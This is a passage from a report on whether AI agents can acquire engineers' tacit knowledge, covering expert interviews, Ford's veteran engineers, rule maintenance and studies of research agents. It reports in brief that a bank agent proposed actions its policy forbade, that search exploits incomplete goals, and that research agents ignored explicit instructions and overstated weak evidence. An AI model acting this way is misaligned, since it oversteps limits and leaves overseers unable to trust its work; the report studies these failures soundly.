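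Ulan uulu and colleagues describe much of this knowledge as tacit, yet they also say that the experts stated clear rules that could go straight into code. In this report's terms, that knowledge was undocumented rather than tacit, like the simulation length that MatClaw was given in one sentence. The study therefore suggests that where experts can state their rules, two short interviews and some testing may be enough to improve an agent noticeably.

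Yu and Zhao wrote bank managers' reasoning into about 200 lines of instructions, and found that they also had to spell out what the agent must not do. Without these prohibitions, it suggested reassigning underperforming staff, which the bank's personnel policy ruled out. Adding the full specification cut such violations from an average of 2.1 per answer to 0.1. The researchers counted the violations themselves, on 20 questions they had written to show the method's effects. Drawing out the causal reasoning took about 15% of the effort, while connecting the agent to the bank's data took 60%.

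### Reasons to withhold knowledge

These methods all assume that the expert wants to help. An engineer who alone knows the foundry's limits is hard to replace, but that may change once the limits are in an agent's instructions. She can answer every interview question truthfully and still leave out the exceptions, and the interviewer will not be able to tell this from ordinary forgetting.

Danielle Li of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and her co-authors surveyed American workers. La Nación reports that the workers believed they had a great deal of uncodified knowledge about their organisations and could withhold much valuable information from their employers. In an experiment, the researchers offered to buy participants' survey data. People who had first watched a video explaining how such data could help train AI were less willing to sell.

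La Nación reports the direction of these results but not their size. The survey also measured what workers believe, and people may overestimate how much only they know. The experiment is stronger evidence because the participants turned down money. Even so, declining to sell survey answers is very different from hiding a casting limit from a colleague who asks.

Companies can record people at work, which doesn't require them to volunteer anything. Call centres have done this for years. But when Meta set up a programme to log its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements as training material for AI, the employees objected strongly. Recording can also change how people work, because those who know they are on camera may follow official procedures instead of their usual practice. A recording of a foundry engineer's screen also doesn't show what she was thinking when she rejected a drawing.

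A firm that wants candid answers therefore has to give experts a reason to provide them. It could pay them for their time, credit them for the rules they contribute, and give them a continuing role in reviewing the agent's designs. These measures don't remove the conflict of interest if the firm does plan to cut the experts' jobs.

### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford appears to have made passing on knowledge part of the job, but a simpler story spread in 2026. In the TechRadar opinion piece *AI has exposed the biggest knowledge gap in business*, an executive of a training company wrote that Ford rehired 350 veteran engineers after its AI and automated systems failed to deliver quality work.

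Ford's own statements support only part of this. TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, which reports on a call with journalists, says Ford hired the 350 over three years, many of them former employees and others from suppliers. Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* quotes a company statement that Ford had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Ford (2026) says it hired roughly 300 veteran engineers. So some were rehired, others were new, and some may never have left. None of these accounts shows that Ford had dismissed the same people to make way for AI.

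The claim that AI fell short has better support. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told the journalists that the company had mistakenly expected a high-quality product from "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements". This is an unusually direct admission that the stated requirements left out something Ford's experienced engineers knew. The veterans now train younger staff and have reprogrammed some of the AI tools, though Ford has not published what they changed. They also hold mandatory weekly reviews to look for likely failures in a design before it reaches the factory, a company-wide version of showing experts wrong drafts.

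The engineers' contribution is harder to judge. In June 2026, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in JD Power's survey of problems in the first three months of ownership, up from tenth a year earlier. But Ford had also reorganised its engineering and manufacturing, replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, brought in suppliers earlier and overhauled its software testing. Ford attributes its largest improvement, in infotainment, to software. Quality also improved across the industry that year (JD Power, 2026). Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in America, although recalls lag behind improvements in design because they mostly involve older vehicles.

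Ford still uses AI. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company uses a camera system in 33 plants to check details such as hose and electrical connections. It is much easier to specify in advance what a properly connected hose looks like than to specify everything that might go wrong with a new design.

### Keeping the rules current

A rule captured from an expert describes the work as it was at the time. Cho and colleagues note that knowledge may already be out of date by the time an organisation has documented and shared it. Yu and Zhao list the same weakness in their own method, which specifies the causes of a missed target once and treats them as constant, so they recommend revising the specification periodically. They also warn that the same instructions may produce different results on another language model, so a firm should retest its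 rules when it changes models, even if nothing in the workshop has changed.

An outdated rule is much harder to discover when it has become too strict than when it has become too loose. If the foundry's equipment wears and can no longer cast walls under 5 mm, the agent's 4 mm arms will come back as scrap and somebody will correct the rule. If the foundry instead buys equipment that can cast 3 mm walls, the agent may keep designing 4 mm arms for years, each a third heavier than it needs to be, because nobody who follows the rule tries a thinner wall.

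The firm therefore has to look for them. It can store a date and the name of a responsible person alongside the reason for each rule, so that a purchase of new casting equipment prompts someone to check the wall limit. It can also ask the foundry to cast a 3.5 mm sample from time to time. An agent could help by listing the rules that add the most weight or cost to its designs, since those are most worth testing.

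Somebody still has to judge the sample. Young engineers used to learn from routine drawings. If the agent has taken those over, then after the foundry engineer retires, the firm may have nobody who can tell whether its 4 mm rule still holds.

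## Is tacit knowledge a lasting barrier?

A foundry that loses the only person able to judge its 4 mm rule might hope that an agent could eventually take her place. People who doubt this usually rely on some version of the following argument:

1. Expert know-how decides whether many engineering designs work.
2. An important part of that know-how is unwritten.
3. An automated system can use only what people give it, what it has learned in training and what it can find out for itself.
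4. It cannot learn or find out the missing part at an acceptable cost.
5. Full automation of such work will therefore stall or produce unacceptable designs.

The conclusion is about full automation, so agents could still do most of the work while an engineer supplies the knowledge they lack. It applies only to designs that depend on that knowledge. It also assumes that the firm doesn't change the task, although firms often simplify a task until a machine can do it.

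### Which premises are in dispute

Most people would agree that know-how decides whether many designs work. The TEA laser builders needed more than written sources, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed their tests. We do not know how many designs depend on such knowledge. Written knowledge is enough for some demanding work, since the stent agent reduced simulated strain by a third within limits that people had written down.

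The second premise is also true, but some unwritten knowledge is knowledge an expert could state. Where researchers have identified what an agent lacked, a sentence or a short list of rules was often enough to supply it, as with MatClaw's simulation length. These cases may make the barrier look lower than it is, because researchers can report a missing rule only after somebody has put it into words. Knowledge that nobody can state will rarely appear in their studies.

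The third premise is close to a truism, since it lists every way a system could acquire knowledge. Older versions of the argument were narrower. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) described conventional programming, where a programmer has to understand every step of a task before a computer can carry it out, so nobody can write the program if people cannot state the steps. This holds for scripts, but a system that learns from examples does not need to be given the steps. The dispute is therefore about the fourth premise, which concerns what a system can learn or find out and what resources that takes.

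### The case for a lasting barrier

In the same paper, Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that computer scientists disagreed about how capable machine learning could become. Some expected it to match or exceed human abilities as data and computing power grew. Others suspected that it would only ever be right on average and would miss many of the most important exceptions. An average can mislead, as in the case of the ordering program that confused bolts with washers. If one order in 5,000 contains a part number with a leading zero, a program that ignores leading zeros still handles 99.98% of orders correctly.

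Autor used chairs to illustrate the doubt. A rule that a chair has legs, arms, a seat and a back excludes many chairs, and a looser rule admits tables. A program can learn from labelled photographs instead, but it may miss that a chair is made for a person to sit on, and so accept a traffic cone. Current language models can explain why a traffic cone makes a poor seat, which makes the example less convincing, but the worry still applies to a part whose purpose only a few people at one firm know.

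The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, went further and denied that experts follow hidden rules. With his brother Stuart, he described five stages of skill, from novice to expert. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed, while an experienced one responds to the engine and the traffic without consulting any rule. Dreyfus thought that an expert who is asked for her rules falls back on the ones she learned as a beginner. If so, even a patient interviewer will fail to extract her expertise as rules, because it does not consist of rules.

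Dreyfus aimed this objection at programs built from explicit rules, which today's models are not. He recognised that neural networks escape it, but he also objected that a set of examples never determines how to treat a new case. People mostly agree on what counts as similar because they have similar bodies, needs and upbringings, and a network without these may extend its examples in ways that people find absurd. The foundry's records of 60 mm arms are a small example, because they fit a fixed minimum thickness and a minimum proportional to length equally well. Language models have learned from text written by people with bodies and needs, which weakens this second objection but does not remove it.

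Collins's strongest point is that some knowledge is part of a community's practice, and keeping up with it means taking part in that community. Suppose a customer has always accepted a small casting mark on a pump housing, then starts installing the pump where visitors can see it. Engineers who talk to the customer soon stop accepting the mark, but nobody changes the drawing. A model trained on the engineers' past decisions would still accept the mark.

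Training a larger model on more public text will not teach it local facts that no public text contains. For example, one supplier's threaded inserts may run slightly large, or the crane at one end of a hall may be unable to lift the heaviest mould. Each of these facts matters to only a few people, who have little reason to write it down, and it may be out of date within a year.

### The case against

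Machines have already mastered skills that nobody could explain to them. Examples include chess and face recognition, which Polanyi used to illustrate tacit knowledge. According to La Nación, Enrique Ide of IESE, a Spanish business school, regards finding patterns that people cannot describe as one of AI's distinctive features. On this view, experts don't have to explain what they know, because their work already contains it. A model can learn from a brand's past advertisements, for instance, because they reflect the writers' judgement.

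Ten years after his paper on Polanyi's paradox, Autor had come to a similar view of what AI can learn. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) calls AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge", so he no longer offers much support for the claim that machines cannot acquire it. He still expects AI's main role to be advising and alerting the people who make decisions.

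Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a broader case in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the field into their programs. This helped at first, but search and learning, which are general methods that made better use of growing computing power, eventually did better. If engineering follows the same course, a firm that spends years collecting its experts' rules may find that a system that learned from experience does better without them. The study in which rules inferred from tutors' replies outperformed the tutors' own account fits this view, although most of the gain came from a warmer tone.

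Agents can also find knowledge they lack by reading papers, running tests and searching a firm's records. Celonis, a German software company that La Nación mentions, analyses data from business systems to discover how firms actually handle invoices and purchases, which may differ from the official procedure. MatClaw kept a file of lessons that it reread before every step. One failed job was therefore enough for it to learn that input files must be uploaded before a remote calculation starts, a detail of that particular computing cluster that no textbook would have covered.

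Local facts may be less of an obstacle than they seem, at least in software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents are good at solving problems with its internal research systems, which no public text fully describes. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with such problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from a company that sells such agents, but it is what one would expect when an agent can read the code and see at once whether a repair works.

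A firm can sometimes avoid needing the missing knowledge, an approach Autor called "environmental control". Robots install windscreens in car factories, where every car arrives in the same position, but technicians replace broken ones because each repair is different. A firm could likewise require all its cast walls to be at least 6 mm thick. Nobody would then have to judge whether a thinner wall was possible, but the bracket's arm would weigh 50% more than the 4 mm version. The extra weight may be acceptable for a valve bracket, but would not be for most aircraft parts.

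### What feedback each method needs

The critics' examples all come with plentiful feedback. A face-recognition system trains on photographs labelled with the right names. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing tens of millions of games against itself, each with a definite result. The methods engineers might use instead vary a good deal in how much feedback they get.

| Method | Feedback it needs | Where engineering has it | Where it runs short |
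|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from labelled examples | The right verdict on each case | Photographs of good and bad hose connections | Faults too rare to appear among the examples |
| Trial and error against a score | A quick result that reflects everything that matters | Software with thorough tests | Products whose faults appear years later |
| Reading | A sign that a published method suits the case | Standard calculations with known answers | One plant's own limits |
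| Experiments | A test of the right property in realistic conditions | Trial castings | Corrosion and wear |
| Work records | Decisions linked to their outcomes | Returned orders | Mistakes that experts prevented before anyone recorded them |

Chess also has complete rules. A move that leads to checkmate is good even if every grandmaster finds it ugly, so a program doesn't need the grandmasters' taste. An engineer's tacit knowledge includes both how to reach a good design and what makes a design good. Sutton's general methods are excellent at reaching a stated goal, but if that goal leaves something out, more search makes an exploit more likely, as it did with the steel beam. Learning can help fill in what's missing only if the feedback reflects the unwritten constraints.

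*The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2026) describes how NotCo passed some of its chefs' tacit knowledge to an AI system. The company, founded in 2015 to make plant-based versions of animal foods, used a system called Giuseppe to propose recipes. One early recipe for milk contained dill, which turned the milk green. Chefs saw the problem at once, and the company began giving the system its tasters' and chefs' verdicts on colour, flavour and texture. By 2021, more than twenty chefs and food scientists were testing over a hundred recipes a month. The product that reached American shops contained pineapple and cabbage, a combination the chefs were unlikely to have tried.

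Food is close to an ideal case, since a bad recipe costs little and tasters notice the fault within seconds. The account relies largely on press reports, patents and company statements, and it does not show how much the system's proposals improved with the feedback. OpenAI's chief economist co-wrote it, though OpenAI did not support the work. Even so, it shows that an unwritten constraint was discovered at little expense because somebody made the product and looked at it.

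Rare failures give much weaker feedback. Suppose a design flaw causes one bracket in 1,000 to crack each year. To have a 95% chance of seeing one failure, the firm would need about 3,000 bracket-years of use. If it sells 500 brackets at the start of each year, it reaches that total at the end of the third year. By then the agent may have put the same flaw into dozens of other designs, and a single cracked bracket does not reveal the cause.

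Slow feedback can be just as limiting. Suppose the foundry knows that a 2 mm wall fails and a 6 mm wall succeeds, and wants to find the thinnest wall it can cast, in steps of 0.5 mm. Three trial castings are enough if each one halves the range, for example at 4 mm, then 3 mm, then 3.5 mm. At one casting a week, an agent that could order castings would have the answer in three weeks. If the foundry instead needed the thinnest wall that survives ten years of vibration, the same three tests would take 30 years. Engineers shorten the wait by testing several thicknesses at once and shaking them harder than in service. But shaking a part too hard may break it in a way that would never happen in use, and judging the limit takes expert knowledge.

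Whether a cost is acceptable depends on how often the firm will use the answer. The earlier test for whether to ask a question multiplied p, the chance of failure, by L, the loss, for a single design. If finding a rule costs K and removes that risk from N future designs, it is worth the cost when

K < NpL.

If a failure costs 5,000 and is 20% likely, preventing it saves an average of 1,000 per design. Three trial castings at 300 each cost 900 in total, so they pay for themselves on the first design. A vibration test costing 60,000 pays for itself only if the firm will make more than 60 such designs. The fourth premise therefore holds for only some rules, even within one firm, and is most likely to hold for a one-off product.

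Chatterji and colleagues point out that once a machine has acquired knowledge, a firm can copy it to other machines at little cost, which it cannot do with a human expert's knowledge. In the formula, copying raises N. Copying helps most with general knowledge, such as how thin walls behave in common alloys. A fact about one foundry is useful only in designs for that foundry, however many copies of the agent exist, so it may still make sense to leave local facts to the people who work there.

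Asking those people is usually cheapest, while they still work at the firm. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes how experts pass on tacit knowledge through direct involvement, which makes their time the bottleneck. Beginners cannot easily borrow to pay for this training, because no lender could verify or seize the skills they gain, so they work in exchange for the experts' attention. If agents take over the routine drawings, beginners lose the work they offer in exchange, fewer of them become experts, and finding the next missing rule may cost more.

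### Evidence from AI research

AI research ought to suit agents, because the tools are all software and many experiments take only hours. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, the central question of an unpublished paper. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table have shifted from what a model worked with before. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to produce a paper fit for a leading conference, and researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

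The graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. But the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical fault they could not fix was a bug in the software that ran them. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. They were too pessimistic about the engineering, but most of those surveyed also expected the papers to fall short for lack of creativity and judgement, and the graders' criticisms matched that prediction.

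The agents failed to judge how strong their evidence was. One planned about 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six measures, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of that kind could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". An AI reviewer the agent consulted had raised the same objection but listed it among many minor ones. The agents generally answered such criticism by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

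This supports the defenders, even though the objection was in writing and the agent had read it. The agent did not treat the objection as fatal, and researchers learn through practice to judge which of twenty criticisms is fatal to a paper, a skill they find hard to put into words. But unwritten knowledge does not explain the whole failure, because the agents also ignored explicit instructions, and both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit.

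Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, and they plan further runs with newer models. The papers also had to be original, which is a higher standard than most engineering work, such as designing a bracket, has to meet.

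The AI reviewers give critics some encouragement. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. If it can tell good research from bad, developers could use its feedback to train agents with better judgement. But Kirgis and colleagues had no good AI-written paper to test it on, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. A more lenient reviewing tool had recommended acceptance of early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

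OpenAI's figures cover more ordinary research work. The company says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

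OpenAI does not break down the interventions by cause, so it is unclear how many were due to missing knowledge. A researcher may have stepped in to supply an unwritten rule, correct an ordinary mistake or change her mind about what she wanted. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. It does show that much of this work was not fully automated, even in a field with quick feedback and at a company with a strong incentive to automate it. An agent that needs one intervention in an eight-hour task may still save the researcher most of the day.

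### Where the two sides disagree

Critics of the idea that tacit knowledge is a lasting barrier expect AI systems with more data and better reasoning to handle unusual cases too, as they already do in tasks that once seemed out of reach. Defenders reply that the most important cases in engineering have the least data, because good engineers prevent them. Past progress does not settle this, since most of it came in fields where feedback was quick and easy to get. Better physical reasoning might help even without data. An agent that understood how molten metal freezes could predict that a 2 mm wall would be difficult to cast, though probably not that a particular foundry's limit was 4 mm.

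They also disagree about what acceptability is. If it is a fact about the product, such as whether a wall will crack, an agent can in principle discover it, but if it depends on what a community will accept, somebody has to keep telling the agent. Chatterji and colleagues compare the chefs' repeated corrections to socialising the machine. For Collins, socialisation means taking part in a community, and a system that only receives verdicts on its recipes may not qualify. The firm needs tasters on either view, because people's expectations of milk could change. Human engineers depend on other people too, because they have to ask customers what they want.

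Critics and defenders also disagree about judgement of what matters. Critics expect training to overcome the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found, while a follower of Dreyfus would attribute them to the agents having no stake in the result. The critics' view would gain support if agents improved by learning from a reviewer that reliably recognised good work. If agents learned to satisfy the reviewer but experts still rejected their papers, the defenders would have the better case.

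Finally, the two sides often compare agents with different people. An agent looks poor beside an engineer with 20 years at the same foundry, but she also had to learn the foundry's limits after she arrived. A fairer test would place an agent and a newly qualified engineer at the same foundry for a year, with the same records, trial castings and returned parts, and count how many of each one's designs came back. If the agent did as well as the engineer, the fourth premise would be false for that foundry. But the result would not show that full automation is possible if both had learned the 4 mm limit by asking the engineer already there.
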